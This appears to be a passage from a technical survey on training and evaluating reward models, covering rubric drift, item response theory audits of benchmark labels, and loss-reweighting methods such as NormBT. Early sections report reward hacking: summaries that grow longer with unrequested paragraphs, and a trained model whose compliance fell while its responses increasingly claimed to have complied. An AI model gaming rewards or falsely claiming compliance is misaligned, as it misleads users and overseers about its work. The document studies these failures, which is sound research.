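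Without a limit, the right-or-wrong reward also led to longer and longer summaries, some with an added paragraph listing jobs that the member might like. Arora and colleagues penalised summaries longer than 150 tokens and gave a reward of −1 to any with more than one paragraph. With these rules, summaries from the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward raised the area under the ROC curve for LinkedIn's own engagement predictor from 0.743 to 0.769.

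Rubric writers can drift in a way that a length limit would not catch. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a rubric writer with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the preferred response got the higher total and 0 for a tie or a lower total. Average accuracy on preference pairs rose from 68.1 to 69.1 percent, but the rubrics became less similar to those that experts had written for the same prompts. On instruction-following prompts, overlap with the expert rubrics, measured by F1, fell from 46.3 to 38.1 percent.

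The relative reward itself causes much of this. A requirement such as writing entirely in Spanish adds nothing to the reward if both responses meet it or both break it, because they then tie. A graded criterion such as accuracy nearly always separates them. During training, the share of strict pass-or-fail rules fell from 66 to 53 percent, and ties fell from 4.1 to 1.4 percent of pairs. Subtraction cancels whatever the two responses have in common, which here includes requirements that matter when the rubric judges the next response.

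Results conflict on how training with such a judge affects a language model. Liu and Wang, who both worked on Rubric-ARM, used it as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent on a strict test, and 56 of its 541 responses explicitly claimed to have complied, compared with one before training. Xu and colleagues had also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning using Rubric-ARM, but they reported a rise from 72.5 to 76.2 percent on the same test.

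## Estimating pair difficulty and reward-model ability together

Most of the corrections so far compare results on the same pair, but reward models aren't always tested on the same pairs. One team may report accuracy on its own held-out pairs and another on a public benchmark. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, treats each preference pair as a test question. It estimates each pair's difficulty and each model's ability together, using a table of which models ranked which pairs correctly.

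### The Rasch model

The simplest version bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each pair $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ is right on pair } i)=\sigma(\theta_m-b_i).$$

A reward model is right half the time on pairs whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of being right by about 2.7. The algebra is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward model in place of the chosen response and the pair in place of the rejected one.

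Solving for ability gives $\theta=b+\ln\left(P/(1-P)\right)$. Suppose model C is right on 80 percent of pairs with difficulty −1, and model D is right on 60 percent of pairs with difficulty +1. Then C's ability is −1 + ln 4 = 0.39, and D's is 1 + ln 1.5 = 1.41.

| Model | Difficulty of its pairs | Accuracy | Ability | Predicted accuracy on the other model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | 80% | 0.39 | 35% |
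| D | +1 | 60% | 1.41 | 92% |

D is the better model despite its lower accuracy. But C's predicted accuracy of 35 percent on D's pairs is suspicious, because guessing would get half the pairs right. A common extension adds a floor for guessing, changing the formula to $0.5+0.5\,\sigma(\theta-b)$. With the same difficulties, C's ability becomes −0.60 and D's becomes −0.39, so D's lead shrinks from 1.02 to 0.21. C's predicted accuracy rises to 58 percent, almost the same as D's own.

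A floor of 0.5 can also be wrong, because a reward model biased toward long responses can do worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues' model did so on the Hard part of RM-Bench before they reweighted its training data.

### Fitting the model and fixing the scale

A program finds the abilities and difficulties by making the observed table of right and wrong answers as probable as possible. With $y_{mi}=1$ if model $m$ is right on pair $i$ and 0 if not, and $P_{mi}$ for the predicted probability, it maximises

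$$\ell=\sum_{m,i}\left[y_{mi}\ln P_{mi}+(1-y_{mi})\ln(1-P_{mi})\right],\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_m}=\sum_i\,(y_{mi}-P_{mi}).$$

The derivative is zero when the predicted number of correct pairs equals the actual number. A ranking by Rasch ability can therefore differ from a ranking by accuracy only if the models saw different pairs.

Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the program has to fix the zero point. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that ranks language models, shifts the average ability to zero after each step. Versions with more parameters also need a fixed unit. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the average of the abilities towards 0 and their standard deviation towards 1. An ability of 1.41 can therefore be interpreted only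 relative to the other models in the fit.

The data must also link the models. If C were tested only on the easy set and D only on the hard one, adding 5 to D's ability and to the difficulty of all its pairs would change no prediction, so we couldn't tell from the data which model is better. A third model tested on both sets provides the link. If it is right on 88 percent of the easy set and 50 percent of the hard one, its log-odds differ by 2.0, so the hard set is 2.0 units harder. D's log-odds on the hard set are 0.98 lower than C's on the easy set, so D's ability is 1.02 higher than C's.

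Pairs that C and D have both scored can serve the same purpose. If C is right on 50 of 100 such pairs and D is right on 73, the estimated difference in ability is 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.3.

A developer should check for these links directly, because a program that penalises large parameters will return ability estimates even when the links are missing. If nothing linked C and D, the penalty would make the estimated difficulties of the two sets about equal, and C would rank above D.

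*DualEval* and the benchmark audit each gave all their models the same questions, so neither tests whether models can be compared across separate test sets. The closest evidence comes from Land and Bikel, who hid a random tenth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The average negative log-probability of the hidden answers was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for predictions from each question's success rate alone. But with answers hidden at random, the models still have many questions in common, so this is easier than comparing results from two teams that used separate test sets.

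### Discrimination and wrong labels

The Rasch model assumes that every pair separates good models from poor ones equally well. The two-parameter version drops this assumption by giving each pair a discrimination $a_i$:

$$P_{mi}=\sigma\left(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\right).$$

A model whose ability is one unit above a pair's difficulty is right 95 percent of the time if the pair's discrimination $a_i$ is 3, but only 57 percent if it is 0.3. The derivative with respect to ability becomes $\sum_i a_i(y_{mi}-P_{mi})$, so each pair is weighted by its discrimination.

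Good reward models usually disagree with a wrong label, so the Rasch model treats a mislabelled easy pair as a very hard one. A reward model that agrees with the wrong label then gets the same credit as it would for a correct answer on any other pair. In the two-parameter version, the fit can lower the pair's discrimination instead, so that the pair has little effect on the ability estimates.

Land and Bikel use a four-parameter version to find such labels. It adds a floor $c_i$ and a ceiling $d_i$, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would agree with the label:

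$$P_{mi}=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\left(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\right).$$

A hard but correctly labelled pair should have a ceiling near 1, while a mislabelled one should have a low ceiling.

### What the audit found in reward-model benchmarks

The audit covered 114 models, including six reward models, and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks test preferences between responses and three test factual knowledge. Fitting all of the roughly 80,000 parameters at once could settle on a poor solution, so Land and Bikel worked in two stages. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions on which generally better models did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each question twice, with a ceiling of 1 and with a ceiling of 0. They flagged a question if the ceiling of 0 explained the answers better, meaning stronger models were more likely to reject the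 label.

This flagged 874 questions, or 5 percent of those in the fit. The share varied greatly between parts of the reward-model benchmarks.

| Part of benchmark | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat, Hard | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 21% |
| RewardBench, chat | 13% |
| RM-Bench, code, Hard | 12% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics, Hard | 3% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | under 1% |

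Many of the RM-Bench cases pair a very short chosen response with a detailed rejected one that contains an inserted error. The missing detail can be a worse fault than the error. Wang and colleagues used the Hard part of this benchmark as a training target, so some of their improvement on its chat pairs could come from agreeing with doubtful labels.

GPT-5.4 judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against them. It considered 81 percent of the flagged questions mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent of those with a single best answer were mislabelled. However, GPT-5.4 may share the mistakes of the strong models whose disagreement triggered the flags. The method also flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions with trusted labels, apparently because strong models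 tended to choose the same tempting wrong answer.

The audit needs many models to outperform simpler methods, so a developer with only a handful of reward models might as well count disagreements. With all 114 models, 98 of the 100 questions the fitted method ranked as most suspicious were mislabelled, compared with 89 when questions were ranked by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label. With only seven models, the fitted method fell to 71 percent, while a simple count of disagreements reached 75 percent.

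Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 percent of the flagged preference labels, compared with 38 percent for the other reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts each of these agreements as a success. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised for them, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

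### Combining test results with preferences

*DualEval* extends the two-parameter model to graded preferences. Li and colleagues gave 18 language models both test questions with known answers and open-ended prompts from Arena. A reward model scored the open-ended responses. Writing $z_i$ for the standardised score of model $i$'s response and $p_i$ for its estimated probability of success on the prompt, they fit

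$$\sigma\left(\gamma(p_i-p_j)\right)\quad\text{to the target}\quad\sigma(z_i-z_j),$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned constant. If a prompt is so easy that both models almost always succeed, both probabilities are close to 1 and the prediction is close to 0.5. A near-tie on an easy prompt therefore doesn't count as evidence that the two models are equally able.

The joint fit is a compromise between the two sources. On held-out coding prompts, it identified the higher-scoring response in 77.8 percent of clear-cut comparisons, compared with 80.5 percent when models were ranked by average score. Average scores also did better in the other two subject areas that had test questions. But the joint ranking for coding correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from test questions, compared with 0.78 for average scores.

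Replacing the reward model with a less accurate one barely changed the joint rankings for coding and mathematics, where the old and new rankings had correlations of 0.96 and 0.99. For everyday queries, which had no test questions, the correlation was only 0.25. Li and colleagues conclude that known answers stabilise the scale. But with the weaker reward model, the joint rankings were almost the same as those from the test questions alone, so the joint rankings may have been stable mainly because the preferences had little influence on them.

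The fitted parameters also show which questions are most informative. A question's information about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is highest when the discrimination is high and the model is right about half the time. With a discrimination of 1, the standard error of a model's ability after 100 pairs is 0.20 if the model is right half the time and 0.46 if it is right 95 percent of the time. In *DualEval*, the most informative tenth of the questions reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.95. That figure is optimistic because *DualEval* used the full data to choose the questions.

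### Rubric criteria as test questions

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to train a language model that writes responses, rather than a rubric writer. It treats each rubric criterion as a test question and estimates a quality $z$ for each response in place of an ability. A small network predicts a criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and keeps learning as the language model improves. The training reward is the value of $z$ that best explains which criteria the response met, with a mild pull towards zero.

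The shape of the curve turns out to matter. Let $G_j$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. With the logistic function, the log-likelihood is

$$z\sum_j a_jG_j-\sum_j a_jb_jG_j-\sum_j\ln\left(1+e^{a_j(z-b_j)}\right).$$

Only the first term contains both $z$ and the verdicts, so the ranking of responses depends only on $\sum_j a_jG_j$. If all discriminations are equal, this ranks responses by the number of criteria met. Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve instead, which lets difficulty break ties. On medical prompts, it separated 83 percent of the response pairs that met the same number of criteria. But after rescaling, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, so it is hard to tell from data which tie-breaks are correct.

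Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the method than with GRPO using the usual weighted sum of points. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and +0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a single training run. The savings in computation are more convincing. When the program chose the most informative half of the criteria to judge, the Qwen3.5-4B result stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged, and each training step took 24 to 29 percent less time on the two datasets with timing measurements.

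### When the model does not fit

A single ability value may not be enough to describe a reward model. Wang and colleagues' reweighting raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.57 on the Hard part of RM-Bench but lowered them by 0.93 on the Easy part. A change in a single ability would have moved both in the same direction. Land and Bikel found that reward models did better on preference questions than expected from their overall ability and worse on factual mathematics questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units. Estimating a separate ability for each kind of pair would capture these differences but require more data and enough links within each kind.

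Ability also depends on which item response model the evaluator chooses. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two systems with the same accuracy can get different abilities if their errors fall on questions with different discriminations. Suppose all pairs have difficulty 0, and half have a discrimination of 2 and half 0.5. A reward model that is right on only the first half has an ability of 0.86, and one that is right on only the second half has −0.86. The Rasch model gives both an ability of 0. If the evaluator reports only the abilities, readers can't tell which item response model was used.

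Jo and Wilson also object that these models treat errors as independent noise, whereas AI systems make systematic errors that depend on wording and format. A reward model that prefers long responses will fail on many pairs for the same reason, so the usual standard error understates the uncertainty in its estimated ability.

In one case, the Rasch model did much worse than a simple average. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) predicted language models' results on whole benchmarks from a sample of questions, using difficulties estimated from other models. The table gives the average error with 64 questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

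| Benchmark | Average over the sample | Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 0.020 | 0.128 |

On translation, ignoring the new model and predicting the average of the others gave an error of only 0.049. The Rasch error hardly fell, from 0.133 with 16 questions to 0.128 with 64, which suggests a bias that more data wouldn't remove. This is probably because WMT-14 translation scores are continuous, while the Rasch model is designed for answers that are either right or wrong. The preference loss is also continuous, and reducing it to right or wrong discards calibration.

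## Rescaling each pair's update during training

Most of the corrections so far treat the loss as a measurement, but training also uses it to update the reward model. A high loss on a pair doesn't guarantee a large update, because the size of the update also depends on how differently the model represents the two responses internally. That difference is a property of the pair rather than of the model's mistake.

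### Prediction error times distance

Write $h$ for a response's internal representation, the vector from which the reward model's linear final layer computes the score $s=u\cdot h+b$. The constant $b$ cancels in a pair, so the score gap is $g=u\cdot(h_c-h_r)$. The derivative of $-\ln\sigma(g)$ with respect to $g$ is $-\sigma(-g)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient for the final layer:

$$\nabla_u L=-\sigma(-g)\,(h_c-h_r),\qquad \lVert\nabla_u L\rVert=\sigma(-g)\,\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert.$$

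The factor $\sigma(-g)$ is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the losing response. It differs from the model error defined earlier because it concerns one recorded label. The factor $\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$ is the representation distance.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that this distance distorts training. Suppose the model scores two very different responses equally. The prediction error is 0.5, and multiplying it by a distance of 10 gives a gradient of size 5.0. On another pair, the model confidently prefers the wrong response, so the prediction error is 0.9, but the distance is only 1 and the gradient has size 0.9. The tied pair moves the final layer more than five times as far as the misranked pair, even though its loss is only 0.69, compared with 2.30 for the misranked pair.

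The effect on the scores is even more uneven. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how one training step changes the score of any response with representation $\bar h$, assuming that only the final layer learns. With step size $\eta$, the change is

$$\Delta s=\eta\,\sigma(-g)\;\bar h\cdot(h_c-h_r).$$

Applying this to the chosen and rejected responses and subtracting shows that the pair's own gap grows by $\eta\,\sigma(-g)\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert^2$, so the distance is now squared. With a step size of 0.001, the gap grows by 0.05 on the tied pair and by 0.0009 on the misranked one. A scheduler rewarded for the fall in a pair's own loss would therefore also favour pairs whose responses have very different representations in the model. The earlier comparison of such rewards left this out by assuming that all gaps respond equally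 strongly.

For the rest of the network, the distance gives only an upper limit on the gradient, and that limit depends on an assumption about how smoothly the representations change. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the distance and the full sensitivity of the score gap to the model's parameters. It was 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 somewhat later. Among pairs with nearly the same score gap, the gradient grew with the distance.

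Reasoning pairs in RewardBench had the smallest average distances and the smallest gradients. In one pair, the prompt asks for a Go function that finds a number's largest prime factor. The two answers differ by one letter, which makes the rejected one check whether the original number, rather than the candidate factor, is prime. A programmer can tell which answer is right by running both, but the model represents them almost identically.

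### How NormBT works

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's preference loss by a weight that shrinks as the distance grows:

$$w=\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert+\epsilon},\qquad \mu_{\text{new}}=0.9\,\mu+0.1\,\hat\mu.$$

The program measures the distance between the representations at each response's last token, which it has already computed to get the scores. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The program treats $w$ as a fixed number when it computes gradients, so the model can't lower the loss by pushing representations apart.

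Representation distances drift considerably as the model trains, so the running average $\mu$ is used to keep the scale stable. After each batch, the program moves $\mu$ a tenth of the way towards that batch's average distance $\hat\mu$. If $\mu$ is 5.0 and the batch average is 6.0, the new value is 5.1.

For the two example pairs, $\mu=5.5$ gives weights of 0.55 and 5.5. The tied pair's gradient falls from 5.0 to 2.75 and the misranked pair's rises from 0.9 to 4.95, so the gradients now have the same ratio as the pairs' prediction errors. The pairs' gaps still grow unequally, by 0.0275 and 0.005. Dividing by the squared distance would correct that too, but would give even more weight to nearly identical responses.

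The weight $w$ doesn't depend on which response won, so the expected loss on any single pair is $w$ times the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence. The best prediction is therefore still the true preference probability. NormBT only changes which pairs take priority when the model can't fit them all.

It doesn't carry over directly to DPO, where the score is a sum over tokens and no single distance between two final representations describes an update. Razin and colleagues show that a DPO update depends on the specific tokens in the responses, and can lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one but is worded differently. They trained models with a linear final layer and DPO-style models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. On paraphrased responses, the models with a linear final layer ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style models were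 right only about 2 percent of the time.

### Gains by category

Xie and colleagues trained the Gemma and Llama models on two datasets of about 80,000 pairs each. One is a sample of Unified-Feedback, which combines several open datasets, and the other is the curated Skywork dataset. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing the ordinary preference loss with NormBT.

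| Model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

(The average in the second row comes from the category results. The paper's own average for the ordinary loss there is 75.2, but its four categories average 74.7.)

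Accuracy on Reasoning improved in every setting, as the analysis predicts. Accuracy on Chat-Hard barely changed, even though the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback got only 40 percent of those pairs right. Representation distance is therefore not a general measure of pair difficulty, because a model can represent two responses very differently and still score the wrong one higher.

The reasoning gain also held across five random seeds with 40,000 training pairs, at 5.2 points (standard error 2.1). No other category changed by more than about half a point.

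On harder benchmarks, the same Gemma model improved by 1.1 points on RM-Bench, 4.1 on RewardBench 2 and 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations. The largest single gain was 8 points on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, a category where Land and Bikel's audit found many doubtful labels. Accuracy on code did not improve on either of the benchmarks that report it separately, going from 50.2 to 50.1 percent on RM-Bench and staying at 56.1 percent on the other. This is surprising because the paper's examples of close pairs that NormBT gets right are all code. The lack of improvement on code suggests that the RewardBench gain may partly reflect the kind of errors in that benchmark.

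In tests of several variants on Gemma, gradient clipping, which limits the size of the largest updates, recovered about half of the reasoning gain. Replacing the distance between last-token representations with cosine similarity, or with a distance between representations averaged over all tokens, lowered average performance below that of the ordinary loss. Without the running average, accuracy dropped to 67.8 percent, compared with 73.6 for full NormBT and 72.2 for the ordinary loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to drifting distances, but dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall size of every update, so an unsuitable learning rate could explain some of it.

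### Weighting by the size of the preference

NormBT takes no account of how much better the chosen response is. Other methods deliberately let this count, usually because they consider a large difference in quality more important to learn. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes two early versions. Llama 2 subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap, while HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by a weight $k$ of 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference:

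$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\ln\sigma(g-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-k\ln\sigma(g).$$

The margin raises the prediction error from $\sigma(-g)$ to $\sigma(m-g)$, so a pair with a gap of 0 and a margin of 1 has an error of 0.73 instead of 0.50. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that both formulas are arbitrary, because neither comes from a model of how people assign grades such as "slightly better".

The scaled loss can also change the prediction the model learns. Suppose that, on the close pair from earlier, the 60 percent who prefer the first response call it much better (weight 3) and the other 40 percent call the second slightly better (weight 1). The weighted loss is then lowest at a probability of 1.8/(1.8 + 0.4) = 0.82 instead of 0.60. This probability no longer predicts which response a person will choose, though it may be a sensible summary of how strongly people feel. NormBT avoids this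 because it gives both labels the same weight.

Most preference datasets don't record how strongly the chosen response was preferred. *Offline RLHF Methods Need More Accurate Supervision Signals* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates this with a reward model. Its method, reward difference optimization, multiplies each pair's loss by $R^\alpha$, where $R$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, a pair with a difference of 4 gets twice the weight of a pair with a difference of 1.

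The formula works only if the reward model agrees with the label. If they disagree, $R$ is negative, so $\alpha=1$ reverses the update and $\alpha=0.5$ doesn't give a real number. The reward models in the study disagreed with about 30 percent of the human labels on test dialogues, so this is common. A model that reads both responses together and predicts the difference directly was somewhat more accurate, at 71.5 percent compared with 67.5 percent for an ordinary reward model with the same amount of training.

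Three language models judged answers to 300 test prompts in each comparison. With the weights, DPO won 41.7 percent of comparisons on dialogues and lost 37.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RRHF, an older ranking method, gained much more, winning 79.0 percent on dialogues and losing 16.3 percent. One possible reason is that a reward model both ranked the dialogue responses for RRHF and supplied the weights, so the labels and weights couldn't conflict. RRHF's lead was smaller on summaries with human labels, where it won 47.7 percent and lost 38.0 percent.

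The case for weighting by the gap is stronger when the gap is exact. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, train a model to solve problems such as choosing which stops to visit on a route of limited length so as to collect the most prize money. A program can calculate the value of every solution, so it can compare two solutions without a human label. The loss on a pair gets the weight

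$$w=1+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{\bar\Delta+\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the two solutions, $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda=1$ and a batch of two pairs whose differences are 0.01 and 10, the weights are about 1.0 and 3.0.

The version that Zhang and colleagues train adds a loss with weight 1 for the opposite ranking. If the model can fit a pair freely, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better solution a probability of $w/(w+1)$. This is about 0.5 for a near-tie, 0.67 for a pair with an average difference and 0.75 for one with twice the average. Training therefore makes the model more confident about pairs with larger differences, without pushing it towards certainty on near-ties.

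They report consistent improvements over unweighted preference training on four kinds of problem. The method suits these problems because the aim is to maximise total value, so confusing two solutions that differ by 10 loses a thousand times as much value as confusing two that differ by 0.01. Most chatbot answers have no comparable unit of value.

### Which correction fits which purpose

The next table shows how the two kinds of weight affect four invented pairs, all with a prediction error of 0.5. The preference weight is 3 for pairs with a large difference in quality and 1 for the others. The average distance is 5.5.

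| Pair | Distance | Ordinary update | NormBT | Preference weight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and harmful answer | 10 | 5.0 | 2.75 | 15.0 | 8.25 |
| Two equally good essays | 10 | 5.0 | 2.75 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| Correct code and one-letter bug | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 8.25 |
| Two almost identical answers | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

NormBT suits a reward model that must detect small but decisive mistakes, for example when it picks the best of many attempts at the same programming problem. Preference weights suit a system in which large mistakes matter more and the developer can measure their size reliably. With preference weights alone, the pair that differs by a one-letter bug still gets a smaller update than the pair of equally good essays. Only combining the two methods gives the largest updates to both pairs with a real difference in quality.

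How well the combination works depends on the quality of the measured preferences. When Xie and colleagues used rating differences as weights alongside NormBT, Gemma's average was 73.4 percent, no better than the 73.6 percent for NormBT alone. Rating differences without NormBT gave 72.5 percent, which Xie and colleagues suspect is partly due to noisy ratings.

The last row shows NormBT's main risk. The label of an almost identical pair may be essentially random, but NormBT raises its update from 0.5 to 2.75, as large as that of the pair with the bug. Exact duplicates do no harm in the final layer because their representations are identical, so the gradient is zero whatever the weight.

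NormBT can increase or decrease the update from a wrongly labeled pair. If a model ranks a pair correctly but the label is reversed, the prediction error might be 0.9. At a distance of 1, NormBT raises the update from 0.9 to 4.95, but at a distance of 10 it lowers the update from 9.0 to 4.95. Whether NormBT makes label noise worse overall therefore depends on the distances of the mislabeled pairs.

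Mislabeled pairs may well be among the close pairs. A score gap can't exceed the representation distance times the length of $u$, so responses with similar representations tend to have similar scores, and in HH-RLHF the labels on such pairs were the least reliable. Xie and colleagues warn that noisy data and near-duplicates need careful handling, and they removed pairs with identical ratings before training. A developer with noisier data could also cap the weight, or use a comparison model's loss to find doubtful pairs first.

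NormBT doesn't remove the effect of disagreement among people, even with perfect labels. Model A has nothing left to learn from either pair, but its average prediction error is 0.48 on the close pair and 0.095 on the easy one. The close pair therefore still causes updates about five times as large after NormBT equalises distance.

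## Checking that difficulty no longer drives the signal

Every correction described so far can fail, for example because the comparison model is poor or the held-out labels are inaccurate. A developer therefore needs to test the finished signal. The six tests below are ordered roughly by the resources they require. The first four mostly need scores from existing models, and the last two need training runs.

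| Test | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the model and change the mix of easy and hard pairs | The signal moves much less than in test 2 |
| 2 | Keep the pairs and use deliberately worse models | The signal falls at each step down in quality |
| 3 | Reverse a known share of the labels | Reversed pairs are no more common among the top-ranked pairs than in the whole dataset |
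| 4 | Correlate the signal with an independent difficulty measure | The correlation is near zero for the best available model |
| 5 | Train with a random reward and with one based on known answers | The result is clearly above the first and close to the second |
| 6 | Evaluate the policy that training finally produces | It beats a policy trained with the uncorrected signal |

The table assumes that a higher signal means a better model or output, so the sign of a loss has to be flipped. A scheduler uses its signal to pick pairs worth training on, so in test 2 the signal should be higher for a worse model, which has more to learn.

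### Changing the pairs, then the models

To run test 1, a developer can split held-out pairs into easy and hard groups, using an outside measure such as annotator agreement, and compute one model's signal on different mixes of the two. Model A from the earlier example has an average loss of 0.436 when half the pairs are easy and 0.293 when four out of five are. The raw loss fails the test because this change of 0.142 is two and a half times the difference between models A and B on the same pairs (0.057).

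The excess loss over model A is zero for A on any mix of pairs, so it passes. For B, it rises from 0.057 to 0.079 as easy pairs become more common. The rise reflects B's larger error on easy pairs, not a fault in the measure. Test 1 is therefore clearest with the best model available, because that model has the least error to vary between pairs.

Test 2 requires models whose order of quality is already known. Earlier checkpoints usually work, as do copies trained on a fraction of the data. Pulling a model's probabilities towards 0.5 is less reliable, since it can improve an overconfident model. The signal should be lower for worse models in each group of pairs, not only on average. Plain accuracy can fail this test, since A and B are equally accurate on the easy pair.

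An analysis of variance combines the two tests. A's expected losses are 0.199 on the easy pair and 0.673 on the hard pair, and B's are 0.292 and 0.693. The mean of all four is 0.464. The pair averages differ from this mean by 0.2188, and the model averages differ from it by 0.0285. Summing the squared differences over the four losses gives 4 × 0.2188² = 0.1915 for pairs and 4 × 0.0285² = 0.00325 for models. The remaining variation is the interaction, which here reflects B's larger error on the easy pair. The table gives these sums in thousandths, with their share of the total.

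| Source of variance | Raw loss | After subtracting A's loss | After subtracting an overconfident model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between pairs | 191.5 (97.6%) | 1.4 (22.8%) | 10.1 (68.5%) |
| Between models | 3.3 (1.7%) | 3.3 (54.4%) | 3.3 (22.2%) |
| Interaction | 1.4 (0.7%) | 1.4 (22.8%) | 1.4 (9.3%) |

About 98 percent of the variance in the raw loss lies between pairs, and less than 2 percent between models. After subtracting A's loss, more of the variance lies between models than between pairs, and what remains between pairs comes entirely from B's uneven errors. But no one has a comparison model like A, which predicts the true preference probabilities. The last column uses a more realistic model, which predicts 0.99 on the easy pair and 0.80 on the close pair. With that model, more than two thirds of the variance still lies between pairs.

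Only the first row changes, because subtracting the same number from every model's loss on a pair doesn't affect how the models compare. A developer could reduce that row to zero by subtracting each pair's average loss across models. This works well for ranking models but would be useless for a scheduler, because it also removes the information about which pairs have the most model error.

Real losses also contain label noise, so the comparison in test 2 should be paired: compute the difference between two models on each pair, then average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of such a difference as

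$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. Models tend to find the same items hard, so $\rho$ is usually positive and pairing reduces the error at no cost. The paper's worked example has two models with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and it puts the reduction in variance at one third. Its own formula gives one half.

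*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison as a general rule and treats the usual confidence intervals as safe with more than about 100 questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises reporting the correlation alongside the mean difference and its interval. The correlation indicates how much of the models' variation comes from the items they share.

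### Planting wrong labels

Test 3 requires labels the developer knows are wrong. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) has a good design for this. It reverses 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels at random, keeps everything else the same, and gives the estimator only the corrupted labels. If the original probability of a label is $p$ and the share reversed is $\varepsilon$, the new probability is $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$. Reversing 20 percent of labels therefore makes a pair with 95 percent agreement look like one with 77 percent. The condition with no reversals also matters because it shows how the signal behaves on errors already in the data.

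To test a scheduler, a developer can reverse 20 percent of the labels, all on pairs with a clear preference, and then have the scheduler pick the top tenth of the pairs. The scheduler fails if more than 20 percent of its picks have reversed labels.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and it was tested this way. With 20 percent of labels reversed, its average estimate was 0.473 on the reversed pairs and 0.197 on the rest. A reversed pair had a higher estimate than an untouched one 73 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.731). That is good for an error detector, but it would be a failure for a scheduler, which should score 50 percent or less.

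Even a perfect detector can't reach 100 percent on this measure if the original data contained mistakes. If 10 percent of the original labels were wrong, then 10 percent of the reversals corrected a label, and 10 percent of the untouched labels were wrong. The highest possible score is then 90 percent.

Random reversals also don't reproduce systematic errors, such as those made by annotators who favour long answers. In one experiment, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrates the reversals on pairs with a feature unrelated to the true preference. When set up to find reversed labels, the method caught between 27 and 85 percent of them, depending on the setting, and 98 to 99 percent of the labels it flagged were reversed. When tuned for prediction, it mostly gave doubtful pairs less weight instead of reversing them, because wrongly reversing a few good labels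 harmed prediction more than correcting a bad one helped.

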